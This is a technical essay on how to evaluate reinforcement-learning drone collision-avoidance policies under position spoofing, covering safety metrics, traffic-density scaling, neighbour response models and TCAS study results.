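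In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) start with an action-robust policy and expose it to false observations that grow stronger in 13 small steps. At each step they adjust the critic so that the distribution of its prediction errors stays similar to that of the previous step. This is meant to let the policy adapt without losing what it has learned. They then test the policy under spoofing, a kind of attack not used in training.

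This test is not quite independent because the researchers used spoofing results to help select the policy, although they never trained it on spoofing. They compared versions from three stages of training under a small constant spoofing error, with eight moving obstacles, and chose the one with the lowest median number of conflicts.

### Perceived minus true clearance

Panda and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the drone believe it is farther from the nearest obstacle than it is. The false position shifts gradually away from the obstacle, by up to 8 m, and only when the drone comes near. They measure the effect as

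G = smallest perceived clearance − smallest true clearance

Clearance here is the distance to the nearest obstacle. A positive G means the attack hid some of the danger, and a negative G means it exaggerated the danger.

The policy that Panda and colleagues trained had the smallest G at every traffic level, and they conclude that it maintains a more accurate picture of the risk. However, the attacker determines the false position, and the policy cannot correct it. A policy can get a small G by staying far enough from obstacles that the attack hardly activates, or by passing them before the error has built up. G therefore measures how much deception the drone encountered on its path, and is weak evidence of how well the policy coped with it.

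G also leaves out the actual distance. In this invented example, two flights have the same G but very different levels of danger, and the most dangerous flight has a G of zero:

| Flight | Smallest perceived clearance | Smallest true clearance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 m | 150 m | 60 m |
| B | 100 m | 40 m | 60 m |
| C | 20 m | 20 m | 0 m |

The two minimum distances can also occur at different times and involve different obstacles. An evaluator should therefore report the minimum true clearance first, along with the error in perceived clearance at that moment. These figures show how close the drone came to an obstacle and whether the attack made the clearance look larger than it was.

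### High mission success, low safety

Under a constant position error, Panda and colleagues' policy reached its destination in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust policies. They counted a flight as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps, and they warn that this success rate doesn't measure safety. A drone that failed had run out of time but hadn't necessarily hit anything, and one that succeeded may have passed very close to an obstacle.

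Under the attack that hides obstacles, drones still reached their goals with most policies, and the new policy took up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. The shorter flights may reflect efficiency, as the researchers interpret them, but this kind of attack can also shorten flights by making them more dangerous, because a drone is less likely to go around an obstacle that appears far away.

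The study's direct evidence on safety comes from the comparison used to choose the policy, in which all three adapted versions had fewer conflicts than the policy they started from. However, the constant error in that test was only 0.05 units. If a unit is a metre, which the study doesn't state, the attack that hides obstacles was up to 160 times larger. The conflict counts are therefore weak evidence about safety under the stronger attack.

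For drones on fixed routes, arrivals are even less informative about safety. In Zongo and colleagues' simulation, every drone in an episode could arrive despite 18 near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

Counting arrivals and near misses together avoids the problem. In this invented example, an attack hides intruders, so drones stop slowing down for each other:

| Outcome per 100 flights | No attack | Attack |
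|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time without a near miss | 94 | 71 |
| Arrives on time after a near miss | 1 | 28 |
| Runs out of time without a near miss | 5 | 1 |
| Runs out of time after a near miss | 0 | 0 |

The usual success rate rises from 95% to 99%, but the share of flights with a near miss also rises, from 1% to 28%. If the evaluator counts only the first row as success, the rate falls from 94% to 71%.

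## Accounting for traffic density

An attack-strength curve describes a policy only at the traffic density at which researchers measured the curve. Adding drones to the same airspace raises the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) even without an attack, and that number grows faster than the number of drones. An evaluator who compares an attacked run in heavy traffic with a clean run in light traffic will therefore blame the attack for NMACs that the heavier traffic caused.

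### Pairs grow faster than aircraft

An NMAC involves two aircraft, so the number of opportunities for one depends on the number of pairs. N aircraft form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 10 pairs for 5 aircraft, 45 for 10 and 190 for 20.

Doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of aircraft pairs. If each pair keeps the same chance of an NMAC, the airspace has roughly four times as many NMACs per hour. The rate per flight hour only roughly doubles, because there are also twice as many flight hours.

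Density usually means the number of aircraft per unit of area, but *Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (2024), which presents a generator of test problems, defines it as the share of all possible pairs of aircraft that are in conflict. Under that definition, a density of 0.2 means 9 conflicts among 10 aircraft and 990 among 100.

### Estimating encounters in random traffic

Engineers estimate how often two aircraft come too close by using a model from physics that treats aircraft like gas molecules. *Aircraft collision models* (Endoh, 1982) describes this model as one of those for the expected frequency of mid-air collisions.

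Suppose N drones fly at the same height over an area A, and an NMAC occurs when two of them come within a distance d. Seen from one drone, another moves at a relative speed v. In a time t, the circle of radius d around the first drone sweeps out a strip 2d wide and vt long. If the other drone is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the chance that it lies in the strip is

p = 2dvt / A

Multiplying by the number of pairs and dividing by t gives the rate for the whole airspace:

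NMACs per unit of time = N(N − 1)dv / A

Two drones that both fly at speed V, with headings that differ by an angle ψ, have a relative speed of 2V sin(ψ/2). This is zero when they fly in the same direction and 2V when they meet head-on. Its average over all angles is 4V/π, or about 1.27V.

If 17 drones fly at 8 m/s over 1 km² and take no avoiding action, their average relative speed is 10.2 m/s. When a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is defined as two drones coming within 50 m of each other, each pair has a 12% chance of an NMAC in two minutes, and about 17 NMACs are expected across the 136 pairs. The expected number is proportional to the distance limit d, so a limit of 100 m would double it.

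*Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórđarson and colleagues, 2018) tested a three-dimensional version of this model. The model assumes that all aircraft fly at the same speed and their headings, altitudes and positions are evenly spread. The researchers simulated large numbers of airliners and counted conflicts, meaning forecasts that two aircraft would come within 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) and 1,000 ft (305 m) of each other in the next five minutes. When the traffic met all four assumptions, the model was 97.6% accurate. They then broke one assumption at a time.

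| Change to the traffic | Effect on conflicts |
|---|---|
| Speeds vary around the same average | Almost none |
| Most aircraft fly in similar directions | 19–23% fewer than the model predicts |
| Aircraft crowd into some altitudes | Chance of a conflict per pair rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2 |
| Aircraft crowd into the centre of the airspace | More than the model predicts, by the researchers' own reasoning |

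Delivery drones are likely to violate the last two assumptions, since they may share a narrow band of heights and converge on the same depots. If the same number of drones fly in half the area, the formula gives twice as many NMACs.

### Routes, crossings and merges

Traffic on fixed routes differs more from random traffic. On the crossing and merging routes that Zongo and colleagues simulate, drones on the same route depart at least 30 seconds apart, which keeps them at least 600 m apart at 20 m/s. Pairs on the same route make up about half of all pairs, and they have no NMACs before the merge unless a drone changes speed. The random-traffic estimate would give them the same chance of an NMAC as any other pair.

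Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, replace the area with a timetable. They treat each route as a stream of arrivals and calculate the chance that a drone on one route reaches the crossing within a critical window of s seconds around a drone on the other. Let λ be the number of arrivals per second on the other route, and F(u) the probability that the gap between two successive arrivals there is shorter than u. The chance is

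P = λ ∫₀ˢ [1 − F(u)] du

If no gap is ever shorter than s, F is zero over the whole window and P is simply λs.

For a right-angled crossing in Zongo and colleagues' airspace, s is about 14 seconds. With one drone a minute on each route, a drone has a 23% chance of an NMAC there without avoidance, which comes to 14 NMACs per hour. How that number changes depends on where the extra traffic goes:

| Change in traffic | NMACs per hour at the crossing, without avoidance |
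|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Twice as many drones on one route | 28 |
| Twice as many drones on both routes | 56 |
| Extra drones on a new route that crosses neither | 14 |

Pair scaling still holds when both flows double, but the number of drones alone doesn't determine the risk. Kendall and Clarke also found that, in hexagonal blocks of airspace, a moderate number of flows did better than either a few tightly constrained flows or many widely spread ones.

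Their method assumes, above all, that the timing of flights on one route is independent of the timing on the other. A dispatcher who staggers departures from a shared depot could remove most conflicts at a crossing without reducing traffic, and an unlucky timetable could put every flight in conflict. An evaluator should therefore report the departures per hour and the minimum spacing on each route, as well as the number of drones.

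### Four to sixteen drones and one spoofer

The July 2026 experiment by Webb and colleagues is closer to random traffic, because its drones fly freely instead of following routes. They deliver packages from three depots in an area of 1 km². A single spoofer crosses the area in a straight line without avoiding other drones. The researchers tested 4, 8, 12 and 16 honest drones, with thirty 120-second runs at each level. They counted any pass within 50 m as an NMAC.

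The drones' planner isn't learned. Twice a second, it projects the states a drone could reach, scores them using rewards the researchers set by hand, and picks the action with the best total. The results show how density affects spoofed traffic in general, but a trained network could respond differently.

In the baseline, the planner trusts every broadcast:

| Honest drones | Pairs, including the spoofer | NMACs per run | NMACs per pair |
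|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.267 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 36 | 1.933 | 0.054 |
| 12 | 78 | 4.933 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 136 | 8.967 | 0.066 |

From the first row to the last, NMACs rise 34-fold and the number of pairs rises 13.6-fold, so NMACs per pair rise about 2.5-fold. Most of that increase occurs between 4 and 8 drones. From 8 to 16 drones, NMACs per pair rise by only 23%, so nearly all of the growth in NMACs comes from the larger number of pairs.

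The second planner is spoofing-aware. It estimates the spoofer's real position from the strength of its signal and keeps drones out of a zone around that estimate. Both planners faced the same 30 random set-ups at each level. Splitting their NMACs by who was involved gives a clearer picture than the totals:

| Honest drones | Drone-drone, trusting | Drone-drone, aware | Drone-spoofer, trusting | Drone-spoofer, aware | Total, trusting | Total, aware |
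|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 1.200 | 1.633 | 0.733 | 0.100 | 1.933 | 1.733 |
| 12 | 3.533 | 3.700 | 1.400 | 0.367 | 4.933 | 4.067 |
| 16 | 6.767 | 6.767 | 2.200 | 0.233 | 8.967 | 7.000 |

With the trusting planner and at least 8 drones, a pair that includes the spoofer has an NMAC more than twice as often as a pair of honest drones. At 16 drones, the rate is 0.14 per drone-spoofer pair, close to the 0.12 that the random-traffic formula gives for drones with no avoidance. The false broadcast seems to have removed most of the planner's protection against the spoofer. The match may be partly luck, since the formula assumes that all drones fly at the same height and their top speed for the full two minutes.

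Some of this danger may arise because the spoofing aircraft does not avoid other aircraft. A run in which it flies the same path but broadcasts its true position would show how much danger the false position adds. A run without the spoofing aircraft would also help, because some near misses between drones may occur when one swerves to avoid the false position.

The spoofing-aware planner greatly reduces near misses with the spoofer, but at 8 and 12 drones it has more near misses between honest drones than the trusting planner. In the 30 runs with 8 drones, near misses with the spoofer fell from 22 under the trusting planner to 3 under the aware one, but those between honest drones rose from 36 to 49, offsetting about two-thirds of the reduction. Steering around the zone may push drones towards each other, although with so few runs the increase could also be chance. At 16 drones, the aware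 planner removes 89% of the near misses with the spoofer but only 22% of the total, because three-quarters of the near misses under the trusting planner did not involve the spoofer.

Webb and colleagues write that their approach had a lower total in every scenario, but their results for 4 drones contradict this. Their approach had 0.300 NMACs per run against 0.267, or 9 events against 8 in 30 runs. That difference is too small to show that the defence does harm, but it isn't an improvement.

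They attribute the near absence of spoofer events at 4 drones to "sparse geometry". The smaller number of pairs can't fully explain it. If each of the 4 drones had met the spoofer as often as each of the 8 did, the trusting planner would have had about 11 such events in 30 runs, but it had none. The paths in the 4-drone scenario probably also differed, for instance in how often they crossed the spoofer's line.

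### How density changes an attack's reach

In *Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, Pieper (2024) falsified the observations of one aircraft among cooperating aircraft that all ran learned policies. The tests used *AAM-Gym*, a simulator that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for such algorithms. The attacker needed no access to the controller's internals. The attack raised the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which reduced compliance with standard aviation safety measures at several traffic densities. Training the policies against worst-case observations made them more robust.

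This master's thesis, finished about two years before the drone studies by Zongo and his co-authors, shows that deceiving one aircraft can harm safety at more than one traffic level. That does not establish whether crowding makes the attack worse, because crowded traffic has more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) even without an attack. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the extra NMACs caused by the attack at each density with the growth in the number of aircraft pairs.

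An attack on one of N aircraft directly affects N − 1 pairs. As traffic gets denser, the number of affected pairs grows, but their share of all pairs, 2/N, shrinks from half with 4 aircraft to an eighth with 16. A fleet-wide average can therefore make the attack look milder in dense traffic even when it has become more dangerous for the target. Evaluators should report the target's near misses separately, as Webb and colleagues do for the spoofer.

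An attacker who deceives the satellite receivers of all drones in an area affects every pair of drones, so the number of affected pairs grows with the square of the number of drones. If the attacker deceives only a fraction f of the drones, about 1 − (1 − f)² of the pairs include at least one deceived drone. Deceiving 10% of the drones affects 19% of the pairs, and deceiving half affects 75%. Evaluators who vary traffic density should state whether they hold the number or the share of deceived drones constant.

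In denser traffic, more neighbours act on the same false broadcast. If drones are spread at random, a circle with a radius of 500 m contains about 3 drones at 4 per km² and about 13 at 16 per km². The average distance to the nearest neighbour falls from 250 m to 125 m. If the NMAC limit is 100 m, the average distance at the higher density exceeds it by 25 m, which is less than half of the 60 m by which the attacker in Zongo and colleagues' study can shift a position.

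In dense traffic, a correct response to one neighbour can endanger another. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) explains that two agents have only one collision constraint to satisfy, but with more agents nearby the constraints can contradict each other. The agents may then become gridlocked or take an action after which a collision is unavoidable. Jardin (2004) used models based on real air traffic data to show that resolving one conflict can set off a chain of others. An attack that causes a single wrong manoeuvre can therefore lead to near misses between aircraft that received accurate data, and the chain can spread to more aircraft when traffic is dense.

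Higher traffic density helps the defender in one respect, because more drones can receive the spoofer's signal. Locating the spoofer from signal strength takes at least four receivers, since there are four unknowns: its three coordinates and its transmitter power. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, the root-mean-square position error was 334 m with 4 drones, a third of the width of the airspace. It fell to 72 m with 8 drones, but adding more made little further difference, with errors of 57 m for 12 drones and 64 m for 16.

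Their results also cast doubt on whether the system is fail-safe when receivers are badly placed. They expect it to be, because greater uncertainty should enlarge the zone that drones avoid. But the zone's largest radius averaged 82 m with 4 drones and 88 m with 16. The zone was smallest where the position error was largest, so the drones were avoiding a small zone that was often in the wrong place.

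More receivers may help less in real traffic than in the simulation, which does not model limited channel capacity or lost messages. Every additional drone also transmits on the shared radio band. If messages collide in dense traffic, fewer than four drones may report the spoofer's signal at any moment, even though 16 are close enough to receive it.

### Choosing the densities to test

Testing at a single traffic density can rank policies in the wrong order. In the circle test by Roux and colleagues, one method let only the higher-priority aircraft of each close pair turn. It had the lowest share of NMACs with 3 to 5 aircraft, so an evaluator who stopped at 5 would have recommended it, but it did worse than several of the other methods as more aircraft joined.

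An average over many traffic densities also hides the effect of density. Aziz and Wei group results by the largest number of aircraft present at once. In their training airspace, with accurate data, an older network design had 0.008 NMACs per episode with up to 5 aircraft, 0.080 with 6 to 10, and 0.337 with 11 or more. The overall average was 0.081, about ten times the rate in the lightest traffic and a quarter of the rate in the heaviest. Much of the rise may come from the growing number of aircraft pairs, since 3 aircraft form 3 pairs and 15 form 105. Their preferred network had almost no NMACs in any group, but it kept aircraft near their desired speed only 49% of the time in the heaviest traffic, compared with 84% in the lightest.

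Grouping episodes by the number of drones present has a drawback, because the policy influences that number. The average number of drones in the air equals departures per second multiplied by the average flight time. If a drone departs every 15 seconds and flies for 500 seconds, about 33 are in the air. If an attack halves their speed, there will be about 67, forming about four times as many pairs. The evaluator should therefore use the same fixed departure rate with and without the attack, and report the resulting number of drones as an outcome.

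Three or four density levels, each double the one before, cover a wide range with few runs. At least one should be above the densities used in training. Aziz and Wei warn that a policy optimized for moderate traffic may become unsafe in heavy traffic or too cautious in light traffic. Their own density bands don't test this in the training airspace, because training already included up to 20 aircraft. In an early test outside training, *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) trained a policy on the simplest of four airspaces and ran it in the other three without further training.

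The policy's design may suggest another density level. The network in Zongo and colleagues' study has room for five intruders within 500 m. In randomly spread traffic, the average drone has more than five neighbours in that range once the density exceeds 6.4 drones per km². Above that density, the policy can't observe every nearby drone, even with accurate data.

Conflict counts also need care near the edges of the simulated airspace and at the start of a run. Sunil and colleagues counted conflicts only in a central region, because aircraft near the boundary have fewer neighbours, and they let traffic build up for an hour before recording anything. Routes, heights and the spoofer's path should stay comparable across density levels, so that the 4-drone and 16-drone scenarios differ only in traffic.

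The results should show clean and attacked runs side by side at each density. In this invented example, the policy trained with 20 to 40 drones in the air:

| Drones in the air | Within training range? | NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, clean | NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No, lighter | 0.5 | 9 |
| 20 | Yes | 1 | 19 |
| 40 | Yes | 2 | 39 |
| 80 | No, heavier | 12 | 130 |

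Up to 40 drones, the NMAC rates on clean data and under attack both roughly double each time traffic doubles, as pair scaling predicts. At 80 drones, pair scaling predicts about 4 NMACs on clean data and 79 under attack. The actual clean rate is three times the prediction, so crowding alone makes the policy perform worse, and some of the 130 NMACs under attack would occur without it.

Multiplying the number of aircraft per unit of area by the square of the NMAC distance gives a useful figure for comparing crowding across studies. It is 0.043 for Webb and colleagues' 17 drones. For 20 aircraft in Aziz and Wei's training airspace, which has a radius of 30 nautical miles (56 km) and an NMAC limit of 500 ft (152 m), it is about 0.00005. By this measure the drones were almost 900 times as crowded, although the gap is narrower in practice because the training airspace concentrates its traffic on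 two routes. An operator who needs a single overall rate should weight the rate at each density by the flight hours expected at that density.

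## Accounting for how other agents respond

Two tests of the same policy, with the same attack and traffic density, can give different results if the other aircraft respond differently, because either aircraft may be able to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A controller's safety score therefore partly reflects how well the aircraft around it avoid collisions.

### A crossing that depends on both drones

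Suppose drones A and B are each 400 m from a right-angled crossing and fly towards it at 20 m/s. Each can hold its speed or change it at once by 7.71 m/s, which is three of the 2.57 m/s steps in Zongo and colleagues' study. If A then flies at speed a and B at speed b, their smallest separation is

400 × |a − b| / √(a² + b²)

| | B slows down | B holds its speed | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0 m | 131 m | 203 m |
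| A holds its speed | 131 m | 0 m | 90 m |
| A speeds up | 203 m | 90 m | 0 m |

Changing speed prevents a collision only if the drones end up at different speeds. If both slow down equally, they still collide, but 12.5 seconds later. If only one slows down, they pass safely. If only one speeds up, they pass 90 m apart, which is an NMAC under the 100 m definition.

An evaluator can't tell whether A was right to slow down without knowing what B does. If the simulator makes B hold its speed, A passes safely at 131 m, but if B is a copy of A and also slows down, they collide.

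Two drones running copies of one policy have particular difficulty here because they observe mirror images of the same situation. Suppose the network treats mirror images alike, so that each drone independently slows down with probability p. They stay 100 m apart only if exactly one of them slows down. The probability of this is 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50% whatever the network has learned. In practice, the drones rarely reach a crossing at exactly the same moment, and they choose again every second, so a chance difference between them can grow.

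Training can also produce a convention, for example that the drone coming from the right goes first. A convention works only among drones that share it. If B belongs to another company whose policy learned the opposite convention, both drones may give way, or neither may. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, avoids this problem because the two units coordinate by radio, so that one pilot gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

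### Choosing a response model

The evaluator has to decide how the other agents behave, and each choice biases the result in its own way.

| Response model | What the other agent does | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same learned policy | Runs a copy of the controller under test | Too safe if real neighbours use other policies |
| Different policy | Runs a network trained separately | Either way, depending on the pairing |
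| Rule-based system | Follows fixed rules | Too safe if real traffic departs from the rules |
| Human with a delay | Responds correctly after some seconds | Too safe if people also ignore or misread advice |
| No response | Keeps to its plan | Often too dangerous, but hides conflicts that two responses cause |
| Recorded motion | Repeats a recorded track | Either way |
| Hostile agent | Moves so as to cause an NMAC | Too dangerous for ordinary traffic, too safe if the attacker is unskilled |

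Zongo and colleagues use the same learned policy for every drone in a run. Their reduction from about 18 to 5 NMACs per episode under the strongest attack therefore applies to a fleet in which every drone has the robust policy. An operator who updated drones gradually would fly some with the old policy and some with the robust one, and the published results don't show how safe that mixed fleet would be.

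Avoidance rules can also assume that other aircraft will cooperate. ORCA, the rule used in the simulation by Veara and colleagues, has each aircraft make half of the necessary correction. If a neighbour makes no correction, the aircraft at first makes only half of the correction it needs.

Recorded tracks give realistic motion, but the recorded aircraft can't react to the controller under test. If that controller slows down, a recorded drone behind it stays on its recorded track and may cause an NMAC that a real drone would have avoided. Recorded tracks can also make an unsafe controller look safe. If the recorded B slowed down at the crossing to let the original A pass, a controller that ignores B passes it safely at 131 m, while a careful one that slows down collides with it.

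Surviving a hostile agent is weak evidence that a controller is safe, because a better method of steering that agent might have caused a collision. A collision doesn't necessarily show a fault in the controller either, since no controller can reliably escape a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. An evaluator can replay each hostile encounter with a controller that knows all the true positions, and report separately the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that even this controller couldn't prevent.

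Webb and colleagues didn't test a strategic attacker, but they point out that one could position itself so that the drones receiving its signal lie nearly in one plane, which would make the attacker harder to locate.

### When one pilot ignores TCAS

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) measured how much the other aircraft matters in crewed aviation. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They ran each encounter with different equipment and pilots. Responding pilots began to climb or descend five seconds after the first advisory, while non-responding pilots ignored every advisory.

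The table gives the risk ratio, the number of NMACs with TCAS divided by the number without it. One aircraft always has TCAS and a pilot who responds to its advisories. The European figures come from earlier simulations that included only part of the version 7.1 upgrade.

| The other aircraft | Risk ratio, US encounters | Risk ratio, European encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, and the pilot responds | 1.59% | 2.0% |
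| Has TCAS, but the pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

In the US encounters, the ratio rises sixfold when one pilot stops responding, even though the other aircraft's software and pilot are unchanged. The upgrade that the study evaluated had a far smaller effect, lowering the ratio from 1.61% to 1.59% when both pilots responded. Because the 1.59% figure depends on both pilots responding, it does not measure the performance of a single TCAS unit.

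The NMACs that TCAS itself causes increase about 14-fold, from 0.31% to 4.27% of the original number, while those it fails to prevent increase about fourfold. One likely reason is that a coordinated advisory relies on the other aircraft moving in the opposite direction.

Cooperation also hides the effect of difficult encounters. The European model has more climbing and descending aircraft, whose future height is harder for TCAS to predict. This barely changes the ratio when both pilots respond, but doubles it when only one does. An evaluator who tests a learned policy only among cooperative neighbours may likewise conclude that the type of traffic doesn't matter.

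Espindle and colleagues also paired the old version of TCAS with the new one and found a ratio of 1.60%, which falls between the ratios for two old units and two new ones. This is reassuring for TCAS, but it is weak evidence about mixes of learned policies, which have no comparable way to coordinate.

Real traffic contains both kinds of pilot. If each pilot independently ignores TCAS in 10% of encounters, both respond 81% of the time, one responds 18% of the time and neither responds 1% of the time. With no response from either, TCAS has no effect and the ratio is 100%. The overall ratio is then

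0.81 × 1.59% + 0.18 × 9.61% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 4.0%

The 1% of encounters in which neither pilot responds account for a quarter of the remaining risk. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, criticises earlier validation studies for leaving this case out. Here, omitting it would lower the result to about 3.0%.

Modeling pilots as either responding correctly or not responding also leaves out those who do the opposite of what TCAS advises. Monitoring by EUROCONTROL between 2001 and 2005 found unexpectedly many such cases after the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Some pilots who should have reduced their rate of climb increased it instead. TCAS version 7.1 replaced that wording with "Level off, level off".

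### Late and inconsistent responses

Stroeve, at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, simulated pilots with more varied responses in four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would bring the aircraft within NMAC range if nobody acted. The delay and strength of the response varied from run to run. Some pilots decided once whether to obey, some could change their minds at each new advisory, and others always responded. Pilot behaviour was typically the largest influence on the probability of an NMAC, and it mattered much more than the choice between TCAS and its successor, ACAS Xa.

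Responding late to an advisory can be worse than not responding. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa pass 659 ft (201 m) apart vertically if both pilots respond in the standard way. If the second pilot does nothing, they still pass 450 ft (137 m) apart, because ACAS Xa issues the first pilot a climb advisory instead. If the second pilot responds late, that aircraft starts to level off just as the first one begins to climb, causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

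The same thing can happen at the drone crossing. If A slows down at once and B never reacts, they pass 131 m apart. If B also slows down, but τ seconds later, it has gained a lead of 7.71τ metres by then, and the smallest separation is 7.71τ/√2 metres. This is 27 m for a 5-second delay and 93 m for a 17-second delay, so B's late response turns a safe pass into an NMAC in both cases.

In *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean cite trials in which remote pilots took 17 seconds on average to act on early guidance, including the time to consult air traffic control. They answered urgent advisories in about 2.8 seconds, but individual times ranged from under 1 second to over 10. They followed 94% of initial instructions to turn, but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. A model in which pilots always comply after the same fixed delay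 leaves out this variation in both timing and compliance.

Stroeve and colleagues also found encounters in which two uncrewed aircraft never got past each other. Each steered away, turned back towards its route and met the other again. In one case, the aircraft eventually passed each other when their pilots had a delay of 14.5 seconds, but remained stuck until the simulation ended when the delay was 4.5 seconds. Such a deadlock may never cause an NMAC, so evaluators also need to count the flights that fail to arrive.

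Sensor errors broke the deadlock in three of ten runs. When the pilots responded to early guidance after the short delay, and only by climbing or descending, errors also reduced the share of runs that needed an urgent advisory from 11.1% to 1.9%. Some aircraft had stayed at the same height because they kept making the same move, and the errors made their moves differ. Weak spoofing could help two copies of a learned policy in the same way. If NMACs fall slightly as an attack begins, the evaluator should check the clean test for many exact ties before concluding that the policy is robust.

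Adding errors after a simulation has finished is also unreliable, because the aircraft react to each other. Past TCAS studies often simulated encounters without altitude errors and then adjusted the final vertical distance. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), Stroeve compared this shortcut with simulating the errors throughout. In encounters with turns or changes of climb rate, the full simulation gave NMAC probabilities 6–8% higher for TCAS and 10–63% higher for ACAS Xa. An error can change the advice to one pilot, whose manoeuvre then changes the advice to the other. A spoofing test must therefore feed the false data to the controllers during the run.

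Testing one aspect of a response at a time can also mislead. In *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) found that making either the average delay or the probability of responding twice as bad roughly doubled ACAS Xa's NMAC probability. Separate changes to the delay settings raised that probability, but making them all worse together lowered it, and the thesis does not explain why.

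### Learned policies among uncooperative aircraft

Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution*, tested learned policies among aircraft that don't cooperate. A ground-based service uses the policies to keep drones and air taxis apart, but it can direct only some of the traffic. They trained several versions with position noise, lost communications and sensor defects. The most resilient version had a third as many critical safety violations as a baseline trained in ideal conditions.

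That version also remained robust in mixed traffic when the uncooperative aircraft had what the study calls static intent, but it was modestly vulnerable when all the traffic was uncooperative and had dynamic intent. Evaluators should therefore test both kinds of unresponsive aircraft. An aircraft that keeps to its plan is predictable, while one that changes its plan for reasons unrelated to the drone may turn towards a drone that has just moved out of its way.

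The threefold improvement is encouraging, but it applies to disturbances such as noise and lost messages, not to errors chosen by an attacker. The comparison with a baseline trained in ideal conditions also doesn't show which part of the training helped. Even with the improvement, Fremond and colleagues consider it hazardous to mix drones with crewed aircraft when the service has only a short look-ahead time.

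### How a deceived drone affects its neighbours

Spoofing can make one drone behave unexpectedly towards neighbours whose data are accurate, and the danger depends on how those neighbours respond. Suppose B normally slows down at a crossing and A goes first, so they pass 131 m apart. An attacker makes A detect a nonexistent aircraft ahead, so A slows down too. If B follows the convention and slows down as usual, they collide. If B doesn't respond to A at all, they still pass 131 m apart. If B notices the change immediately and speeds up instead, it compensates for A's mistake and they pass 203 m apart.

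The pattern reverses if A is the drone that should give way and the attack hides B from it. A then holds its speed instead of slowing down. It collides with B if B is unresponsive, but a cooperative B can slow down and restore the 131 m separation. Testing with cooperative neighbours might therefore make A's policy appear to resist the attack when B did all the avoiding.

B's correction may in turn endanger drones behind it. Suppose drone D follows B at a distance of 180 m. When B slows by 7.71 m/s to avoid the deceived A, D comes within 100 m of B after about 10 seconds unless it slows too. The attack has then caused an NMAC between B and D, called a secondary conflict, even though both drones received accurate data and B responded correctly.

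Encounters with only two aircraft can't reveal secondary conflicts. To examine whether the new "Level off" advisory might push aircraft towards others nearby, Espindle and colleagues rebuilt real encounters from radar data around Boston, including any third aircraft within 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and 10,000 ft (3 km) of height. Two-thirds of the encounters that the new advisory would affect included a third aircraft. The change caused no additional advisories involving third aircraft, but the team could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded advisory sequences and third aircraft, so the check was limited.

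For drones, evaluators can sort each NMAC by how many of the two aircraft acted on false data:

- both, which shows what happens when neither can correct the other
- one, which shows how well an undeceived neighbour compensates
- neither, which includes the secondary conflicts

Some NMACs in the last group would have happened without the attack. To estimate the secondary ones, the evaluator should run the same traffic without the attack and subtract the NMACs among the same undeceived drones. The evaluator must choose which drones to deceive before either run and leave some undeceived, because an attack on the whole fleet leaves the last group empty.

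The rise in NMACs among honest drones under Webb and colleagues' defence may also be a secondary effect. With 8 honest drones, the rise is only about 1.4 times its standard error, calculated from their published spreads, while the drop in NMACs with the spoofing aircraft is about 4.6 times its standard error. The drop is therefore clear, but it would take more runs to confirm or rule out the rise.

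### Crossing who is deceived with who responds

A test matrix separates these effects. The rows differ in which controllers receive false data, and the columns differ in how the neighbour behaves. The invented example below gives NMACs per 1,000 encounters between a tested drone and one neighbour. If neither aircraft tried to avoid the other, there would be 100.

| Who receives false data | Neighbour runs the same policy | Neighbour follows fixed rules | Neighbour responds late | Neighbour doesn't respond |
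|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Tested drone only | 6 | 10 | 25 | 90 |
| Neighbour only | 5 | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Both | 60 | 55 | 70 | 90 |

The rows describe what the controllers receive, which may differ from where the attack enters. For example, a spoofed satellite receiver on the neighbour gives both drones false data, so the encounter belongs in the row where both receive false data.

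In the second row, where only the tested drone is deceived, it has 6 NMACs among copies of itself and 90 with a neighbour that doesn't respond. The neighbours' avoidance accounts for most of the good result, and the deceived policy alone prevents only a tenth of the NMACs. An evaluator who ran only the first column's tests would miss how badly the policy does with a neighbour that responds late or not at all.

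The last column can be used to check the simulator. False data can't change the behaviour of a neighbour that doesn't respond, so in that column the first row must match the third, and the second must match the fourth. If either pair differs in runs with the same encounters and random seeds, the simulator has an error.

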